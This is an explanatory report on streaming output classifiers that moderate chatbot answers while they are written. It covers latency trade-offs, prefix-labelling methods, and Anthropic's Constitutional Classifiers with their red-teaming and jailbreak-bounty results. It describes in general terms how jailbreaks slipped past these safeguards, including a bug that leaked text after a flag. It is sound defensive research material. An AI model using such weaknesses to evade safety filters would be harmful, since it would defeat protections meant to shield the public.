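A service can avoid these disappearances by checking text before displaying it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same two modes for Azure OpenAI that Amazon offers. By default, the service holds back each chunk until the filter has checked it, but it can instead check text while displaying it. In this parallel mode, Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 English words. In the company's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the song begins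 to appear before the filter ends the answer.

Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and parallel checking for uses such as internal programming tools. Customers who choose parallel checking should build their apps to erase text already on the screen. Microsoft also warns that its copyright commitment to customers may not cover material that the filter flags late.

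OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to the company's filtering toolkit, describes two options. The default holds the whole answer until every check finishes. The other displays the answer while the output checks run, though checks on the user's input still come first.

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The longest wait without streaming was 7.4 seconds. The streaming test displayed text before checking it, so readers would wait less but might see text that then failed the check. The test was small, and longer answers would widen the gap between the two waits.

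The next table uses invented speeds to show the trade-off. In this example, the model writes 50 tokens per second, the answer has 600 tokens, and each check takes half a second.

| Method | Wait before the first text | Harmful text shown before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 12.5 seconds | None |
| Hold each chunk of 100 tokens | 2.5 seconds | None from the chunk that the filter catches |
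| Show text at once and check each chunk in parallel | Almost none | Up to 125 tokens |

The 125 tokens are a full chunk plus the 25 that the model writes during the check. Smaller chunks reduce both the wait and the exposure, but they require more checks and give the classifier less new text to judge each time. Holding chunks is less safe than holding the whole answer, because an early chunk may look harmless until a later one reveals its purpose. Its safety depends on how well a classifier can judge an answer from the part written so far.

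A provider can also make only some users wait. Besides delaying answers to users it suspects, OpenAI runs extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Most users still see answers quickly, and the delay applies to the requests where exposure would be most dangerous. But legitimate biologists and security researchers wait more often than other people.

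### What withdrawal cannot undo

Deleting a post late still keeps it from people who have not yet seen it. This is rarely true of a chatbot's answer, because its only reader is usually the user who asked for it, and she has already read it. She may remember the text, copy it or take a screenshot, and the service cannot undo any of these. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) quotes the opening of an answer that DeepSeek had withdrawn, so anyone can still read that part.

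Amazon's filter has the same limit. It can mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, when it holds text back. AWS does not support masking in the parallel mode, where the number may already have reached the user. If the recipient is a program, it may have saved the text or acted on it before the stop signal arrives.

Removing text after it appears can still limit harm when the user is not trying to keep it. Models usually write faster than people read, so someone who comes across disturbing material by accident may have read only the first lines before it disappears. But someone seeking forbidden instructions can record the screen from the start, so the service can only keep them from getting text it has not yet sent.

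## How can a classifier judge an AI answer before it is finished?

A classifier can judge an unfinished answer fairly well if its developers train it on unfinished answers. On public test sets, the best streaming classifiers score within about three points of classifiers that read the whole answer, and they often flag a harmful answer in its first few sentences. There is less evidence that they stop an answer at the right moment. Developers disagree about when an answer becomes harmful, and some classifiers react mainly to the user's question.

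### Two answers with the same beginning

An unfinished answer can look harmless just before it becomes harmful, or alarming just before the model refuses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Li and colleagues describe an answer that begins by condemning poaching but, after the word "However", gives a step-by-step guide.

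Suppose a film website has a chatbot that must not reveal endings, and a user asks about the last scene of a murder mystery. The table gives invented classifier scores for two possible answers. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of a spoiler.

| Text added | Answer that names the murderer | Answer that keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|
| "The film is set on a night train." | 0.05 | 0.05 |
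| "In the last scene, the detective gathers the passengers" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "and tells them that the murderer was" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "the conductor." / "someone they all trusted, but I won't say who." | 0.97 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier stops both answers just before the final piece. The user doesn't learn who the murderer was, but she also loses a harmless summary. If the threshold is 0.8, she gets the whole harmless answer, but the classifier stops the other one only after the model has written "the conductor". She will see those words unless the service held them back for checking.

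Even a better classifier would face this choice, because the two answers are identical up to the word "was" and must receive the same score. If 60 of every 100 answers with this beginning go on to name the murderer, the lower threshold prevents 60 spoilers and cuts off 40 acceptable answers.

A classifier also cannot tell from the user's prompt alone whether the answer will be harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, partly because many of these prompts tried to override the model's instructions instead of asking for something dangerous. But the models differed in which prompts led them to give harmful answers. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful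 answer, only 18 did so with all seven.

### Why training on complete answers is not enough

The simplest streaming classifier is a full-response classifier that someone runs again and again on the growing prefix. Studies usually measure how well this works with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 80% precision and 67% recall has an F1 of about 73%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Li and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 for detecting harmful answers and the F1 for recognising harmless ones.

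They trained language models of three sizes to classify full responses, then tested them on complete answers and on prefixes. The last column of the table shows their Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge prefixes. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | Full-response classifier, complete answers | Same classifier, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, prefixes |
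|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Li and colleagues found that a full-response classifier raises many false alarms when it judges unfinished answers. The largest one they tested missed only 1.6% of harmful answers but wrongly stopped 36.8% of harmless ones, compared with 6.7% when it read them to the end. They had expected it to stop harmful answers late, because it judges better with more text.

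A classifier can probably judge an unfinished answer partly because, early on, most of the evidence is in the question. In the dataset, a filter that stopped every answer to a harmful prompt would wrongly stop 37.5% of harmless answers and miss 1.2% of harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter classifier had very similar error rates, so it may have been doing much the same thing, although repeated checks probably added some false alarms too.

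In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained two versions of Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, on the same data. The full-response version scored 93.4 when it judged complete answers, but 88.1 when a flag on any prefix counted as a flag on the whole answer. The streaming version's score fell only from 93.4 to 92.8.

The size of the gap depends on the material. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two versions on StreamSafe, a dataset that includes models' reasoning before their answers. The full-response version flagged 45.4% of safe texts at some point, against 12.6% for the streaming version. On XSTest, a set of harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions mixed with some harmful ones, the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%. The full-response version also caught more of StreamSafe's harmful texts within two sentences (52% against 37%), so some of its extra false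 alarms came from being more sensitive.

Mishra and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about classifiers trained on complete answers. They trained five, showed them only the beginnings of answers, and measured how well they ranked harmful answers above harmless ones. After 30% of an answer, the classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high as they did on complete answers. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.05 out of 1 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 after all of it.

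These findings are compatible because a classifier may rank answers well at the 30% mark but give them all higher scores than it would at the end, which makes a single fixed threshold work badly. Mishra and colleagues also tested each length separately and did not run a filter that stopped answers. A live filter stops an answer the first time any prefix scores too high. Their results show that the beginning of an answer contains much of the information needed to judge it, but they do not show that a full-response classifier can use that information to decide reliably whether to stop.

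### Learning which words are harmful

The Streaming Content Monitor learns from labels on individual words as well as on whole answers. Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers called FineHarm, and labelled it in four steps:

1. They collected answers that already had a label and generated more with a model that had no safety training. Three moderation tools voted on whether each new answer was harmful.
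2. A language model labelled every sentence as harmful or harmless.
3. They discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole, such as a "harmful" answer with no harmful sentence.
4. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words as harmless.

The monitor then trains with two scorers. One scores each token and the other scores the complete answer. The training procedure minimises a combined error:

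*L* = *α* *L*<sub>tok</sub> + (1 − *α*) *L*<sub>hol</sub> + *β* *L*<sub>logic</sub>

*L*<sub>tok</sub> is the error on individual tokens, *L*<sub>hol</sub> is the error on the whole answer, and *α* and *β* set how much each part counts. The last part makes the two scorers agree. If *c*<sub>hol</sub> is the score of the whole answer and *c*<sub>tok</sub> is the highest score of any token in it, then:

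*L*<sub>logic</sub> = −log(1 − *c*<sub>hol</sub> + *c*<sub>hol</sub> × *c*<sub>tok</sub>)

If the whole answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is −log(0.28), or about 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. To keep the penalty low, the monitor therefore has to give a high score to at least one token in any answer it scores as harmful. The formula barely penalises the opposite mistake, a high-scoring token in a harmless answer, so the word labels have to correct that.

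When the monitor is in use, only the token scorer runs. The 7-billion-parameter version missed 2.8% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it read 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it, which is very roughly 75 words, since harmful answers in FineHarm average a little over 400 words. The monitor stopped about half of harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

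When Li and colleagues required ten harmful tokens instead of one before stopping an answer, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

At the two smaller model sizes, the monitor's score on prefixes came within 0.3 points of the full-response classifier's score on complete answers. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor scored higher than the full-response classifier. However, that classifier did worse than both smaller ones, which suggests that its training went badly, so the monitor's higher score doesn't show that reading less is better. Li and colleagues drew the test and training answers from the same dataset, so the monitor might do less well on answers from other sources.

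### Learning where the harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to find the first point at which an answer becomes unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added small components to an existing language model to classify each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. Text is "controversial" if some services would allow it and others would not.

Most existing safety datasets label only the whole answer, so Qwen3Guard's developers had to locate the point where an answer became harmful themselves. For each position in a harmful answer, they cut the text there and had several language models write the rest. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard then classified the completed texts. If it classified at least 85% as unsafe or controversial, the position became a candidate for that point.

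A second language model then judged the prefix alone, without guessing what might come next. Zhao and colleagues added this check because some models produce harmful continuations from almost any beginning. They took the earliest position that passed both tests as the start of the harm, and labeled every later token harmful and every earlier one safe.

In the film example, 85% of continuations of "the murderer was" might name somebody. But the prefix doesn't reveal who the murderer is, so the second test would fail and the harm would begin at "conductor".

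In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after it judges two tokens in a row harmful. This prevents a single odd score from stopping an answer, but the classifier therefore cannot flag a harmful answer that is one token long. Lenin and colleagues allow for this by having their classifier stop an answer after either two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 or a single score of at least 0.975.

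Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen3Guard on seven English test sets. The streaming version's average F1 was 1.9 to 2.8 points lower, depending on model size. At the largest size, the streaming version scored 81.1 and the other version scored 83.9. These averages overstate the performance of both versions, because the developers used whichever treatment of controversial answers gave the better score on each test set.

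To test the classifier's timing, human annotators marked the earliest harmful sentence in 813 answers. The classifier first flagged harmful content within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Another 569 texts also contained a model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. In these texts, the classifier detected harmful content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

A streaming classifier also needs less computation because it processes each token only once. The full-response version has to reprocess the text from the beginning at each check, so if it checks a 640-token answer every 32 tokens, it processes 6,720 tokens in total.

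### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard estimates how harmful an answer is likely to become. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define the score of a prefix as an expectation, which is an average over everything that might follow, weighted by how likely each continuation is:

*V*(*x*, *y*<sub>≤*t*</sub>) = E<sub>*z* ~ *q*</sub> [*O*(*x*, *y*<sub>≤*t*</sub>, *z*)]

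- *x* is the user's prompt.
- *y*<sub>≤*t*</sub> is the prefix, meaning the first *t* tokens of the answer.
- *z* is one possible continuation of the prefix to the end of the answer.
- *q* gives the probability of each continuation, given the prompt and the prefix.
- *O* is a judge that reads the completed answer and scores its harmfulness from 0 to 1.
- E means the expected value when *z* is drawn according to *q*.

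Nobody can list every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues sampled 16 for each prefix, four from each of four language models. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard scored the completed answers, and the average of the 16 scores became the target for that prefix. If ten of 16 continuations of "the murderer was" named the murderer, and Qwen3Guard scored those 1 and the rest 0, the target would be 10 ÷ 16, or about 0.63. At the last token the answer is complete, so the target is the label of the whole answer.

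The sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard reads the prefix and predicts the average, which took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision in the developers' tests.

Zhao and colleagues also sample continuations, but use their second test to reject positions where the harm would come only later in the answer. StreamGuard acts on predicted harm, so it can stop an answer before the harmful words appear, but it will sometimes stop answers that would have been harmless.

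Kavumba and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model, StreamGuard, with Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict, the setting that treats controversial answers as unsafe. Across six test sets, StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the Qwen model. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard scored 83.6, so StreamGuard closed nearly half of the gap between the two Qwen versions. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0, better than the larger one, and StreamGuard's lead over it was only 0.9 points.

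They also used the 813 harmful answers that Zhao and colleagues had annotated. A flag counted as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence.

| Result for harmful answers | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |

This test barely measures precise timing, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers and none of the answers is safe. A classifier that flagged every answer at its second token would get a nearly perfect score. The XSTest results are more reassuring. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe answers there and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard did not catch more harmful answers merely by flagging more of everything.

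When the developers trained a version of the classifier on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of harmful answers on time but wrongly flagged 6.8% of safe ones. A version trained on the least harmful continuation flagged 82.5% of harmful answers on time and wrongly flagged 4.1% of safe ones.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of harmful answers on time when a small Llama model wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when a small Qwen model did. A chatbot with strong safety training might turn a suspicious beginning into a refusal where the models used to train StreamGuard would have carried on, so StreamGuard would overestimate the danger. It could underestimate the danger if somebody had jailbroken the chatbot.

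### When does an answer become harmful?

The three methods would label the film answer differently. FineHarm's labels would mark "scene", "detective" and "passengers" as harmful, because they are nouns in a sentence that contains a spoiler. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels would begin at "conductor". StreamGuard's targets would rise gradually as a spoiler became more likely.

FineHarm's word labels are the hardest to defend as a record of when harm occurs. Li and colleagues adopted them after two other methods gave unreasonable results, and acknowledge that parts of speech cannot capture everything that makes a text harmful. The labels may still be useful for training. When two answers share a beginning that is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other, the best a classifier can do is learn how often that beginning leads to harm. The Streaming Content Monitor may therefore be closer to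 a forecaster like StreamGuard than its labels suggest.

People don't agree on exactly when an answer becomes harmful either. Zhao and colleagues had people mark sentences because annotators often disagreed about individual tokens. The researchers then discarded answers on which the annotators still disagreed, so the 86% success rate applies to the clearer cases. People also disagree about complete answers. In Mishra and colleagues' study, one annotator considered 161 of 1,050 answers harmful and another only 103.

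Some apparent classifier mistakes may be mistakes in the test sets. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an early version of their classifier, HaloGuard 2.0. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences over what the rules should forbid, with some errors in both groups. The reviewers had an interest in finding fault with the labels, but if the true shares are anywhere near these, a difference of one or two points between classifiers is hard to interpret.

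The choice of labels has a large effect even if there is no exact moment of harm. The simplest method copies the whole answer's label to every token, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also trained to predict that label from prefixes. Wei and colleagues compared copying with a method that moves the labels during training. After each pass through the data, their method finds where the classifier's score rose in each harmful answer and shifts the harmful label towards that point.

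| Training labels | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed | F1 when any prefix can trigger a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer label copied to every token | 137 | 10 | 87.7 |
| Labels moved during training | 38 | 31 | 93.6 |

Moving the labels prevented 99 false alarms but made the classifier miss 21 more harmful answers. No person had marked where the harm began, so the classifier's better score shows that the new labels improved its decisions about whole answers, but not that they correctly identified where the harm began.

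A service can avoid some of this uncertainty by waiting for the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues' classifier, SentGuard, checks one sentence while the chatbot writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. In the film example, it would judge "the murderer was the conductor" as a whole before the user could read it. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Users would have to wait for the first sentence, but the rest would appear with little added delay if the checks kept pace with the chatbot.

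### Is the classifier reading the answer?

A classifier can appear to detect harm early in an answer when it is really judging the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this in November 2026 with 332 pairs of answers. Each pair answered the same prompt, but one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. A classifier that judges the answers should flag only the harmful one.

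The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which it should occasionally have done if it had been reading the answers badly. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before anything harmful appeared.

Of the 144,721 harmful answers used to train the first version of the classifier, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. Because so few became harmful partway through, the classifier could do well in training by judging the prompt. Standard test sets also contain many answers that are harmful from the start, so a classifier that relies on the prompt could still score well on them.

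Lenin and colleagues halved the rate of false alarms by labelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. They then added pairs in which one answer to a prompt was safe and the other harmful. The classifier handled 88% of the test pairs correctly, but its average F1 on standard test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect that it had partly learned to recognise writing styles, because different language models had written the safe and harmful answers.

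For the final version, one model wrote both answers in each pair, and about half of the harmful answers began with safe text. Lenin and colleagues wrote the safe beginning and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm started. They trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 of these answers and averaged its parameters with those of the first version.

HaloGuard's average F1 on six English test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The best full-response classifiers in the comparison also scored 83.6, but they have at least five times as many parameters. The comparison favours HaloGuard somewhat, because its developers used its mistakes on these test sets to decide what new training data to write. They also chose its thresholds on the same sets, although a check with separate halves of the data gave 83.3. The final version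 still missed 19.5% of harmful answers overall and 30.1% on WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks.

Other streaming classifiers may also be relying on the prompt, but the Streaming Content Monitor can't be relying on it alone. A filter that did would wrongly stop over a third of the harmless answers in the FineHarm dataset, while the monitor's largest version stopped only 2.3%. The timing test for StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream is less informative because most of the answers in it become harmful in the first sentence.

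A classifier can also use the chatbot's internal calculations as evidence. ADTGuard, built by Wei and colleagues, reads them as the chatbot produces each token. On answers to one set of harmful prompts, it scored 85.9 when any prefix could trigger a flag, compared with 80.8 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On the public WildGuard test set, it scored lower than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 73.9 compared with 78.3. ADTGuard increased the time to write a 1,024-token answer by about 12%. Wei and colleagues trained a separate version for each chatbot and dataset, so a company would probably have to retrain it whenever it changed the chatbot.

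A classifier can also have a higher F1 than another and still time its decisions worse. In an earlier round of the HaloGuard work, Lenin and colleagues compared the averaged classifier with the copy trained only on the new pairs. The averaged one had the higher F1, 81.0 against 76.3, but it scored only 47.6% on a measure of catching answers that turned harmful partway through, compared with 72.6% for the copy. A service mainly concerned with stopping dangerous instructions before they reach the user might reasonably choose the classifier with the lower F1.

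## How well do deployed output classifiers work, and what follows a flag?

Anthropic's output classifiers block most known jailbreaks, and in the company's tests people needed tens of thousands of attempts for each serious jailbreak they found. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which paid outsiders to attack two generations of the system. It does not show how much of the protection comes from acting while the model is still writing. After a flag, a service can end the answer, replace the text or pass the request to another model. Developers can also train a model to correct itself.

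### Turning written rules into a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first generation. Its developers begin with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the guarded model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The developers turn the rules into training data in four steps:

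1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every allowed and forbidden topic, and then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers add harmless questions and answers, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.

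If a new danger emerges, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

They use the data to train two classifiers. One reads the prompt before the model answers. The other is a streaming classifier that estimates, at each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.

A single high score ends the answer for good, and Sharma and colleagues gradually built this into the training. If *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score at token *t*, the prediction that they train is:

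*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − *ω*) *s*<sub>*t*</sub> + *ω* max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third prediction is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.7, the highest score so far, at the end. The maximum is used because a live filter with a threshold of 0.5 would already have stopped the answer at the second token. Using it from the start can make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then receives a correction.

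### Three tests of the first generation

Anthropic tested different versions of the system in different ways. Two of the tests used red teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can find its weaknesses. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

| | Paid red teaming | Automated test | Public challenge |
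|---|---|---|---|
| System | Early prototype | Improved version | Demonstration version, February 2025 |
| Attacks | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 10, on chemical weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |

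The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its result is weak evidence about a product that people could use. Participants could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. They also found that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied.

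A software error caused what had seemed to be a universal jailbreak in one report. The service sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so the attacker got the text even though the classifier had detected the harm in time.

In the automated test, the improved classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which blocked only 14% of the jailbreak prompts on its own. The prompts were hard because the researchers had discarded any that failed even against a model without safety training. But the list was fixed, so the test didn't measure how well the classifiers work against a person who changes a prompt after it is blocked. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may make the classifiers look more effective than they are.

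The improved classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Most of the increase probably comes from reading prompts. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues used for the estimate, the average conversation had about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so about 97% of what the two classifiers read was input.

At first, no participant in the public challenge came close to getting answers to all eight questions, but four got all eight on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both conditions made the challenge easier than attacking a live service, but real attackers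 can take longer than a week.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, they assume a 95% chance of success at each step. With the prototype, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one, with a 50% chance of success, the other 40%:

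- Unguarded: 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 7.7%
- Guarded: (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)<sup>50</sup> = 0.77<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.0002%

By this arithmetic, the classifiers make success about 36,000 times less likely, and Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at five orders of magnitude. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step makes the whole attempt fail. A partial answer would set someone back much less if they could notice a mistake, ask a follow-up question and try again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model only as an illustration.

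### Reading the answer together with the question

The first output classifier checked the answer without the prompt. Some answers look harmless without the prompt, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a successor that checks the prompt and answer together.

Many of the attacks that defeated the first generation of classifiers also made the guarded model less competent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive poor advice. However, the difference between the two results suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

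The new "exchange classifier" checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. Cunningham and colleagues added other changes in stages and had people try to jailbreak each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

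| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with probes | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks. Participants found four jailbreaks of the older system that drew answers to all eight questions, which took an average of 27 hours each. They found one such jailbreak of the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

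These jailbreak counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break and each discovery was independent, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the first and last systems gives about a 15% chance of a result at least as favourable to the last system. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. They had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds, so the comparison is not perfectly fair.

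### Making the checks cheaper

The exchange classifier took 50% more computing to run than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to the larger one. The larger one then decides whether to refuse, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not interrupt the user.

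This arrangement used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from updating the second classifier and engineering it better, which by itself cut compute by a factor of three. Splitting the work into stages accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in detail. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists.

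In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe instead of a separate language model. As a model writes, it calculates a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model calculates the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

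They changed the training to suit unfinished answers. The probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens, so one odd token cannot cause a stop. Each position *t* in an answer then has a weight that determines how much an error there counts:

*w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*t*</sub> ÷ *τ*) ÷ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub> ÷ *τ*)

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the averaged score, which is negative when the probe classifies the text as harmless, and *τ* controls how much extra weight high scores get. The sum runs over all positions in the answer.

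The two answers about the murder mystery begin with the same words. If every position counted equally, training would push the score for those words towards the middle, because they appear in both a harmful answer and a harmless one. Suppose that, in the answer with the spoiler, the probe scores −4 on the shared beginning and 3 on the murderer's name. With *τ* = 1 and just these two positions, the beginning gets about 0.1% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives the name a high score. In a harmless answer, a high score at any position gets a high weight and a heavy penalty.

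The finished system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its probe found an exchange suspicious, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier read it too. The system then combined their scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. That may be true, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether an attacker who targets the probe can fool it. They tested whether the probe and the classifier complement each other.

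The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first-generation system. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The earlier figure of 23.7% is not directly comparable because it was measured on a different model that needs less computing to run, and the same classifier adds a larger percentage to such a model.

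People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours' work, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the public challenge in 2025 took about twice as many hours in total, and participants found the only universal jailbreak in the last two days.

### Does the benefit come from context or from timing?

The tests give some evidence that classifiers work better when they read the prompt along with the answer. The most relevant comparison is between the first-generation system and the exchange classifier, but the older system also used a smaller model to judge answers, and the two systems guarded different versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little, since earlier work showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The difference in classifier size could still explain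 part of the improvement.

None of the tests separately measures the value of intervening during generation. Both systems in that comparison could stop an answer midway. The fall from 86% to 4.4% came from judging complete answers, so it shows how well the classifiers recognised harm, not how quickly they did so.

Another comparison by Sharma and colleagues separates the check on the prompt from the check on the answer. They took a random sample of prompts from the first red-teaming programme and added the safeguards one by one:

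| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Most of the reduction came from a classifier that acts before the model writes anything. The output classifier then stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks. Its contribution might have looked larger if the researchers had added it first, because the two classifiers probably catch many of the same attacks.

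Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the output classifier stops answers too late. They ran the improved system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, and it blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the answer at the token that triggered the stop and had a language model judge the truncated text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the user would already have received harmful information.

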